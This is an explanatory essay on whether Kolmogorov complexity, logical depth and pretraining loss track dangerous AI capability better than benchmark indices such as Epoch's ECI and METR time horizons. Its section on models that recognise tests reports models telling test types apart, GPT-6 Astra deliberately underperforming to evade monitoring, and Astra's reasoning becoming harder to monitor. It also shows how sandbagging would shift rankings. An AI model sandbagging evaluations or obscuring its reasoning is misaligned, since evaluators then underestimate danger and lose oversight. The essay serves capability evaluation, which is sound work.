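# Do computational depth and complexity measures track dangerous AI capability better than benchmark scores?

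## What is being compared, and what tracking would mean

Some AI developers and regulators set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or a delay before release. The thresholds concern *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if misused or misdirected. A common example is finding and exploiting software flaws. Evaluators rely mostly on benchmarks to judge how close a system is to a threshold. A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes under a stated test setup, which includes the tools it may use and the number of attempts it gets.

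Benchmark scores stop distinguishing strong models once all of them get nearly everything right. Scores also change with the test setup, and a model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly on it. Some researchers have therefore looked for measures based on computation or information, such as how well a model compresses text or how much computing power it would take to reproduce an ability. None of these clearly tracks dangerous capability better than a benchmark does.

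Benchmark scores and compression rank two models that OpenAI released in early 2025 in opposite orders. On the capability index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, o3 scores about nine points higher than GPT-4.5. The index is a single number for general ability, fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. Compression is measured before a model's training is complete. Developers first train a network to predict text, which is called pretraining and produces a base model, and later use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success on tasks. Pretraining loss is how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower loss means better compression. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3.

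AI developers are debating which ranking a safety rule should follow. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued for using perplexity, another way of expressing loss, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply two weeks later by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes the proposal as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that laboratories would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss alone, set between the two models' losses, would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. That looks like a mistake if the index is the better guide to danger. The index probably is the better guide for this pair, but the comparison cannot establish this, because neither number comes from observing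 what harm either model could do.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Several of the proposed measures derive from *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the underlying theory in the 1960s.

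A string of a million zeros has a tiny K, because a one-line program that prints "0" a million times outputs it. A string of a million coin flips, written as ones and zeros, almost certainly has a K close to a million bits, because the flips follow no rule and the program more or less has to contain them. Counting programs shows how rare the exceptions are. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,981 programs at least 20 bits shorter than those strings, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program that saves even 20 bits.

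A million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin flips. An ordinary file compressor can save almost no space on them beyond what comes from using only ten symbols. But a program of a few hundred characters can compute them all, so their K is much closer to that of the zeros. The pi program has to run far longer than the program for the zeros, and K doesn't measure running time. Logical depth is an attempt to measure this, and is defined as the least running time among programs close in length to the shortest one.

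No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and output the first whose K is at least a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than a million bits can output that string.

In practice, people use compressors as stand-ins. In *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, a survey of complexity measures, Dehghani (2025) mentions gzip compression ratios and the related Lempel–Ziv complexity, and notes that such proxies have limits. A compressor gives only an upper bound on K, because it may miss a much shorter description, as with pi. Lower bounds are harder to establish. Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms has a ceiling above which it cannot prove a lower bound on the K of any particular string. If a regulator set a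 limit on K above that ceiling, they could sometimes confirm that an object fell below the limit, by finding a short program, but could never prove that an object had exceeded it.

K also depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant. If one computer can run an interpreter for another's language, any program for the second works on the first with the interpreter attached, so K grows by at most the interpreter's length. This hardly matters for long strings with very different complexities, but for short strings the constant can be larger than the difference under study, and switching computers can change which of two strings is more complex.

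Even if K could be computed exactly, it would not measure ability, because noise scores highest. If the file that holds a model's weights were filled with coin flips, its Kolmogorov complexity would be about as high as a file of that size can have, although the model would output gibberish. A capable system can also have low K. Suppose a system learns superhuman chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone, in a training run that anyone can repeat exactly from the code and a short random seed. Its weights might fill gigabytes, but their K is very small for their size because, as with the digits of pi, a short program can output them. That program consists of the code, the rules and the seed. Dehghani places complexity in the everyday sense somewhere between perfect order and complete randomness, and much of the later theory tries to define that middle region.

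### Four things a measure can describe

Kolmogorov complexity (K) is a property of a string, whereas a benchmark score is a property of the system being tested. Many confusions about complexity and danger come from failing to distinguish between an output, a task, a trained system, and the process that produced the system.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a web server and writes code that exploits it. The output is the exploit, which might be a few hundred characters long, so its Kolmogorov complexity (K) is small. Producing it may have taken a long search, but we can't tell from the string whether the model did the searching or copied the code from a public database. The task is finding the flaw. We can measure the size of the search space or the intricacy of the pattern the solver must spot, but neither measure shows whether a particular system solved the task by reasoning or had seen the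 solution in training.

Measures of the trained system include its loss and the performance it reaches with a given amount of computation. Measures of the process include training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. A rule that identified frontier systems by whether their training used 10^26 FLOP would have missed those frontier models, because better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to reach the same ability.

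Loss and Kolmogorov complexity are especially easy to confuse because both concern compression. A model that gives the next symbol probability p can be used to store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, so its average loss on a text is roughly the compressed size per symbol. Kolmogorov complexity describes the text itself, at the best compression any program could achieve, while loss describes how well a particular model compresses a text that somebody chose. The choice of text matters because some texts can't separate strong models from weak ones. On fair coin flips, for example, no model can average better than one bit per flip, so a trivial program that always gives heads and tails equal probability does as well as the strongest model.

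The distinction also partly explains why loss and the index rank o3 and GPT-4.5 differently. Loss describes each one's base model, while the index describes the finished system after reinforcement learning, so both rankings can be correct. A safety rule has to specify which of the two it covers. The finished system seems the natural choice for a model already in use, but it may not exist yet when developers are deciding whether to continue a training run.

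### Five tests of a measure

To *track* dangerous capability in the sense that a threshold needs, a measure has to give the more dangerous of two systems the higher score. Correlations across many years of models are weak evidence of this, because almost everything about AI systems has gone up since 2022 and any two rising series correlate. Models from the same period that two measures rank differently are better evidence. For example, Epoch AI dates GPT-4.5 to 27 February 2025 and o3 to 16 April, seven weeks apart, so the passage of time explains little of the gap between them.

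A measure that tracks danger should move before the danger appears, because a number that exists only once a finished model is in wide use comes too late to affect its training. Loss does well on timing because it is available when pretraining ends, and Kaplan, though critical of it as a limit, grants that it can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. Cotra and Denain (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That might be an early warning. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such a mapping, a falling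 loss signals that something is coming but not whether it is dangerous.

K cannot be computed, even in principle. A capability index can be, but it needs test results. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model must have at least four benchmark evaluations to receive a general score. Loss is easy to compute for anyone who has the model's weights. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 models with public weights and leaves out one more because it did not fit on the machine. For a closed model, outsiders can get the loss only from the developer.

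Loss is harder to compare across developers. OpenAI's published figures, as Cotra and Denain describe them, cover 13 models on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own codebase. Another laboratory cannot place its models on that scale without the same text. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that scores vary with the training data and with the tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into the units a model predicts. A model with longer units predicts more text at each step, so its loss per unit is higher even if it compresses the whole text equally well. This looks fixable, since Ivanov corrected for tokenizers and ran every model on the same collections of recent text. That method would also work for closed models if their developers allowed it.

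Finally, the measure should be hard to game. Developers who want to look good can train towards popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate some models for that reason. But if crossing a threshold triggers costly safeguards, developers gain by making a capable model look weak. Loss may be vulnerable to this. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be arbitrarily capable. An auditor would catch this, but subtler versions could be harder to spot.

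### The criterion problem

Ranking by danger is the hardest of the five tests to carry out, because it needs an independent assessment of danger to compare the measure with. A capability index is not a reliable substitute, because a measure that reproduces the index will also reproduce any errors it makes about how dangerous a model is. For example, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its base model's perplexity and its release date. The fit accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but this only shows close agreement with the index.

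Epoch AI compares its general index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable within its domain. A model trained narrowly to break into computer systems would be an example. Epoch AI publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which uses tests that the general index leaves out.

We also can't determine whether complexity measures do better than benchmark scores if benchmark scores are the standard of correctness. A new measure that agrees perfectly with the index may be cheaper or available earlier, but it cannot be more accurate. If the two disagree, as loss and the index do over o3 and GPT-4.5, we can't use the index to tell which is wrong.

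Psychologists face the same problem with aptitude tests, and they check the tests against a *criterion*, an outcome outside the test such as later job performance. The most direct criterion for dangerous capabilities is real incidents, but they can be counted only after harm has occurred. They also depend on much besides ability, including safeguards and how carefully people use the model, so a mediocre model can cause more incidents than a very capable one. Controlled studies avoid some of these problems by measuring how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a task that stands in for something harmful. Such studies are slow, and a result about novices may not carry over to experts or to a model acting on its own.

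Completed attacks in realistic test networks are easier to repeat. The evaluator builds a network like a company's and records whether the model gets from a first foothold to its target. A model can still hold back, as it can on a benchmark, and a network without active defenders is an easier target than a real one. But a model that completes the attack has carried out most of the steps a real attacker would need, so the result is much closer to harm than a general index score or a loss.

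## How well benchmark scores track dangerous capability

Any rival measure has to track dangerous capability better than two summary measures that evaluators already use, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both combine results from many tasks, which avoids some of the problems of relying on a single benchmark.

### Fitting a capability index

Averaging scores from different benchmarks doesn't work well. A score of 60% on a hard test can show more ability than 90% on an easy one, and many models have never taken the same tests. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability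 C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Epoch AI gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML it is about 0.37, which gives 59%. The same capability therefore produces scores 13 percentage points apart.

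Epoch AI estimates model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes together from the scores. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other, so the index can compare two models with no benchmark in common. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

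Under this formula, scores near the ceiling are also hard to use. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 ECI points, and a rise from 98% to 99% to about 3.3. A few wrongly marked answers near the ceiling can therefore look like a real difference between two models.

### Estimating time horizons

METR expresses an AI system's ability in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR did this for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a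 program scores the results.

For each system, METR fits a curve relating success to task length t:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here a reflects the system's ability and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the system is equally likely to succeed or fail, so log₂(t) = a/b at that length. If a is 6, b is 1 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2^6 = 64 minutes. This system would complete about 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. The calculation doesn't use the time the AI itself takes.

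*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's estimates. Until then, METR's plot had shown time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, which the update also included. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

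The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is a problem for a capability threshold, which depends on how capable a particular model is, not on how fast models are improving.

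### Evidence from AI research and cybersecurity

General measures of capability agree closely with each other. Across 53 models, *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 between the ECI and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Across 118 model versions, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and another index built from different benchmarks. These results suggest that models differ in something like a general ability, but they don't show that this ability predicts danger. The general upward trend in scores also probably inflates these correlations.

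*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested how well models predict the results of AI experiments. That skill would help a model automate AI research, which some developers treat as a dangerous capability. Prediction scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ECI across ten models, and 0.86 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was excluded. Astra had a higher ECI than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (166.3 versus 164.5), but it predicted results less well than the pattern among the other models would suggest.

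This is weak evidence. With ten models, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9, and the test covered only six experiments. Leaving out the worst-fitting model also tends to raise a correlation. A threshold has to work for models like Astra, since safety decisions mostly concern the newest and most capable systems.

Epoch AI's general index doesn't measure cybersecurity ability directly, because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch builds a separate cyber index. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, estimates their difficulties and slopes together with those of the general benchmarks, and then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Epoch describes similar versions for software engineering and mathematics, but none for biology. It rescales the domain versions to rise at the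 same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a sudden jump in cyber ability, but not whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over several years.

Such a jump seems to have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

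One result outside that index supports Mythos Preview's lead on it. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a test network called Cooling Tower, where the task resembles a real attack. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model did. Epoch AI could not include this result in its calculation because the institute had not published the model's average progress through the attack. The result comes from only one network, and it is not a fully independent check because the index already included the institute's other network.

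The number of serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations also rose, exceeding the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because much of the increase may have come from searching harder. Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Most of the benchmarks in the index test whether a model can exploit a flaw, which is a different skill from finding one. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Cooling Tower is better evidence about the models because they all faced the same task.

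The trends in the two fields also look alike. UK AISI says the length of the tasks that frontier models complete in its narrow cyber suite has doubled every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that UK AISI considers its estimates consistent with METR's. This agreement makes it less likely that the growth comes from one organisation's choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that a model's position on METR's scale predicts its position on UK AISI's.

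None of these scores measures whether a model is inclined to cause harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and how safely they behaved. Information about this inclination is necessary for forecasting actual harm, though not for setting a capability threshold.

### Saturated and flawed tests

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and some recent cyber tests have done so within months. ExploitBench tests whether models can build exploits for 41 real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed it among the new tests that could still separate the leading models. By September, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 39% on a version labelled June–August 2026. The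 label suggests that this version uses flaws from those months. If so, the newer flaws may be harder, or Astra may have seen material about the older ones in training.

Benchmark saturation has already hidden an important difference between two models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first because their scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them. Once harder tests became available, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. A safety decision based on the earlier scores might have treated the two models alike.

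Longer tasks keep a benchmark informative only until models can reliably complete them. The longest task in the British institute's cyber suite takes a person 12 hours, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the longest ones almost every time. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or units of text, per task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without this cap, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, the institute warns readers to always interpret cyber risk results in light of the computing budget behind them.

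METR ran into the same problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes the benchmark behind METR's graph as nearly saturated and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This result could not have shown whether the model had crossed a developer's threshold of, say, 40 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, but these are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

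Tests can also mark answers wrongly. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and runs automated tests on the code it writes. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can inflate scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. In March 2026, a study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

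Raw scores can understate capability when a perfect score isn't achievable. In ExploitGym, models have to exploit each of 898 software flaws to run code of their choice. The benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. On that scale, Astra's reported score of 42.4% would be about 65%.

High scores may also exaggerate what models can do outside tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's tasks are much cleaner than real work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons inferred from the ECI with internal performance data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight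 because they rely on extrapolating from one scale to another and on each company's own way of measuring. But the direction agrees with METR's finding, and the same gap may apply to dangerous tasks such as breaking into a defended company, which are also messy.

### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Overestimating a model's ability leads to safeguards that may be unnecessary, while underestimating it can lead evaluators to approve a dangerous model. A model that does badly on purpose causes evaluators to underestimate it.

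To do so selectively, the model has to identify what kind of test it is taking. In a November 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This ability is narrower than telling any test from real use, but it is still worrying because a model could use the same clues to behave well when its behaviour is being tested, or to do badly when its skills are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that it has to be read alongside the findings on test recognition.

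Astra also sometimes avoided detection in tests by deliberately underperforming, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Researchers had pushed it to evade monitoring in those tests, so the results mainly show that it can do this when pressed.

Developers might not notice if Astra did the same without being pushed. eWeek reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra can better control what its written reasoning shows, and that this reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

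Even modest underperformance could change a ranking. Suppose a model could complete 16% of a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope but holds back and completes only 10%. An estimate of its capability from that benchmark alone would fall by about 2.6 ECI points, which is more than Astra's 1.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 in the comparison above. Holding back on one of 41 benchmarks would affect the index much less, but holding back on most of them could put Astra behind.

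It's unclear whether Astra holds back on ordinary tests of dangerous capability. Its weak results at predicting AI experiments could reflect a lack of skill or a lack of effort, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Whether a threshold needs equal intervals

Even if every test is sound and every model does its best, critics argue that no scale of general AI capability has units that stay the same size throughout, as degrees Celsius do. They conclude that it is meaningless to say that one model improved twice as much as another. Epoch AI's *FAQ*, however, describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

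According to the same page, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. On that conversion, going from one hour to two adds as many points as going from 16 hours to 32, although the second improvement is 16 times as large in hours. The benchmark results don't establish whether points or hours are the right measure of improvement.

If we replace every capability C with C′ = e^(0.1C) and every difficulty D with D′ = e^(0.1D), the formula for the expected score becomes 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^(10α)). This formula predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark and ranks the models in the same order, but a gain of ten points on the old scale now multiplies C′ by about 2.7. The data fit both scales equally well, so treating the original scale as having equal intervals is a choice made by its developers.

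This affects claims about the pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, notes that both time horizons and the ECI sped up around 2024. The acceleration may be real, but at about the same time developers introduced models trained to reason step by step, and researchers wrote many new reasoning tests. If the new tests separate those models more sharply than the old tests separated earlier ones, steady progress could look faster on both scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work whose results are harder to check.

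Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how hard each task was for AI systems, and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A threshold may not need a scale with equal intervals, however. If a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which models meet that condition, as long as their order stays the same. But the size of the intervals does matter if the developer wants to act one doubling before the threshold or predict when the next model will reach it.

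How models rank also depends on the choice of tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. With several abilities, two models can swap places when the weights on those abilities change. A developer setting a cyber threshold should therefore rank models on cyber tasks, ideally including complete attacks on test networks, and use the general index mainly to decide which models to test more closely.

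## Logical depth and attempts to estimate it

A low benchmark score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not use it. Another approach is to estimate how much computation must have gone into something the system produced. Kolmogorov complexity can't provide this estimate because it ignores running time. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth*, a measure that takes running time into account.

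Bennett started from the observation that some objects look as though they took a long time to make. In the abstract of the 1988 paper, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) reprints, Bennett calls a random sequence, a sequence of zeros, a perfect crystal and a gas intuitively trivial. Bennett contrasts these with the human body and the digits of pi, which contain "internal evidence of a nontrivial causal history".

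### The definition and the significance parameter

*Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reproduces three drafts of Bennett's definition of logical depth that preceded his final version. The first defines a string's depth as the running time of the shortest program that outputs it. Under this definition, a small difference in program length can greatly change the depth. Suppose the shortest program for a string is 1,000 bits long and runs for a trillion steps, but a 1,003-bit program outputs the same string in a thousand steps. A depth of a trillion would be misleading, because three more bits eliminate almost all of that running time. Switching to a different computer could also easily change which of the two programs is shorter.

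Bennett therefore let slightly longer programs count. A common form of the definition, which Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues give in *Computational Depth*, is

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| < K(x) + s }

Here U is the fixed universal computer, |p| is the length of program p in bits, T(p) is the number of steps p runs for, and s is the *significance parameter*. In the example above, the depth is a trillion steps when s is 1 and a thousand when s is 4.

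The parameter s expresses how strong the evidence for a long computation is. If coin flips choose the bits of a program, a particular program is about a million times less likely than one 20 bits shorter. So if every fast program for a string is at least 20 bits longer than necessary, any quick explanation of the string relies on at least 20 bits of unexplained coincidence. Raising s lets more programs count, so the depth can only fall or stay the same. Once s is large enough to include a program that contains the string and prints it, the depth drops to the time it takes to print the string.

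Bennett's final version, given in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend* (Bennett, 2018), compares p with the shortest program that outputs p itself, not with the shortest program for x. A program counts if nobody could compress it by s bits or more, even if it is much longer than the shortest program for x.

### Four objects

The shortest program for the million zeros from the first section runs for about a million steps, because it has to write a million symbols. Any program that prints a string of that length takes at least that long, so the zeros are as shallow as a string of that length can be. A long string's depth should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds the string's length, rather than by raw running time.

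A million coin flips are just as shallow, because a program that contains them can print them in about a million steps. Noise has low depth even though its Kolmogorov complexity is high. Bennett adds that a sequence alternating between zeros and random bits is shallow too, since a computer can quickly produce it from the random half.

The logical depth of a million digits of pi depends on the significance level s. A simple method whose running time grows with the square of the number of digits takes about a trillion steps. Faster methods take only billions, but their programs are longer, perhaps by a few thousand bits. At a low s, only the simple method may be short enough to count, while at a higher s, a faster method sets the depth. Pi is deeper than the string of zeros in both cases, though perhaps less deep than people often assume. These step counts are only upper bounds on the depth,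 because someone might find a method that is both short and faster.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) uses a chess endgame table as an example. The table records whether every position with a small number of pieces is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine every entry and fit on a page or two, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny for its size. But filling it in usually means working backwards from the checkmates through all the positions, which takes an enormous amount of computation. So the table is deep, as far as anyone knows. Unlike the digits of pi, it is also useful for a task, because a chess program with it can play those endings perfectly without searching.

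### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Because of this *slow growth law*, depth can serve as evidence of lengthy computation.

The reasoning behind the deterministic case is short. Suppose x has a program p that runs for a million steps and that nobody could compress by 30 bits. Another process, with a 500-bit program, then turns x into y in ten million steps. Running p and then the process is one way to compute y, and it takes about eleven million steps. Nobody could compress the combined program by much more than 530 bits, because a shorter version would give a description of p that is too short. So y has a depth of at most about eleven million at a significance of roughly 530 bits. If q is the length of the process's program and t is its running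 time, then, ignoring small overheads,

D_{s+q}(y) ≤ D_s(x) + t

This argument depends on Bennett's final definition, because if the process throws away most of x, the combined program may be far longer than the shortest program for y, and the simpler formula would then exclude it. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of the law than earlier ones.

A random process can violate the law by chance. For example, coin flips could produce an endgame table, but the probability is negligible.

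A computer can copy an endgame table in far less time than it took to compute, but this is not a counterexample, because the process started with a table that was already deep. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, makes the same point with a flask of sterile nutrient. A single bacterium can quickly fill the flask with bacteria, but the full flask is hardly deeper than the first bacterium. Without that bacterium, the change would be extremely unlikely to happen quickly.

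Bennett also defines an object y as deep relative to an existing object x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. A copy has almost no depth relative to the original. This includes a copy of a trained AI model, because duplicating the weights takes minutes however long the training took. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, also reuses earlier computation, though less directly.

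Two shallow strings can be deep relative to each other. For example, flipping the bits of a deep string wherever a random string of the same length has a 1 produces a string that looks like noise. This string and the random one are both shallow, but their relative depth comes from the deep string, which anyone who has both can recover at once. Encryption of this kind can therefore hide depth completely from someone who sees only the encrypted version.

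### Depth as a gap in bits

Antunes and colleagues propose a simpler variant, which they call basic computational depth. They measure depth in bits instead of steps:

depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x)

K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a time limit t, which depends on the length of x. The gap between K^t(x) and K(x), the length of the shortest program with no time limit, is the number of extra bits the program must include because there isn't time to compute them.

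The gap is close to nothing for the zeros and the coin flips, because the shortest program is already fast. A million digits of pi take about 3.3 million bits to store. The gap could come close to 3.3 million bits if the time limit is too tight for any short program to compute the digits, but it disappears if the limit is generous. An endgame table behaves the same way.

There are a huge number of deep strings, but they make up a tiny fraction of all strings. Antunes and colleagues proved that for any fraction ε between 0 and 1, at least 2^(εn) strings of length n have a gap of at least (1 − ε)n bits, minus a logarithmic term, even when the time limit is exponential in n. For example, at least 2^500 strings of 1,000 bits have a gap of around 500 bits, but these could be as few as one in 2^500 of all strings of that length. The proof lists in order the strings that no short program can output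 within the time limit, and takes the first 2^(εn) of them. Each can be described briefly by its position in the list, but no short description can produce it within the time limit.

The gap is easier to work with than Bennett's definition, but it loses part of the slow growth law. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) showed in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* that no efficient process can increase this kind of depth if certain standard assumptions about hard problems hold. They also showed that some such assumption is necessary, whereas Bennett's law holds without one.

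### Estimates from images and tiny machines

Nobody can compute logical depth in general, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. According to Bennett, proving that a deep object is deep takes exponential effort, and proving that a shallow object is shallow is impossible. The reverse holds for Kolmogorov complexity, where finding a short program for a string proves that it is simple. A developer therefore could not meet a requirement to prove that its model's outputs are shallow.

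One practical substitute for logical depth is the time a computer takes to decompress a file, with the compressed file standing in for the shortest program. Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010), in *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, tried this on 56 black-and-white images of 600 by 600 pixels, including faces, microprocessors, handwriting, fractals, plain colours and random dots. They made each file as small as they could in the PNG format, then timed its decompression at least 30 times in varying order. They also switched off background processes and cleared the computer's memory between runs, since other activity on the machine could easily hide the differences.

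The images fell into eight groups with clearly different decompression times. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took the longest, while random images were in the second-fastest group, after the plain ones. Ranking by compressed size had put the random images near the top. In another test, Zenil and colleagues drew more and more black lines on a white image until it was almost entirely black. Decompression time rose and then fell, as expected of logical depth.

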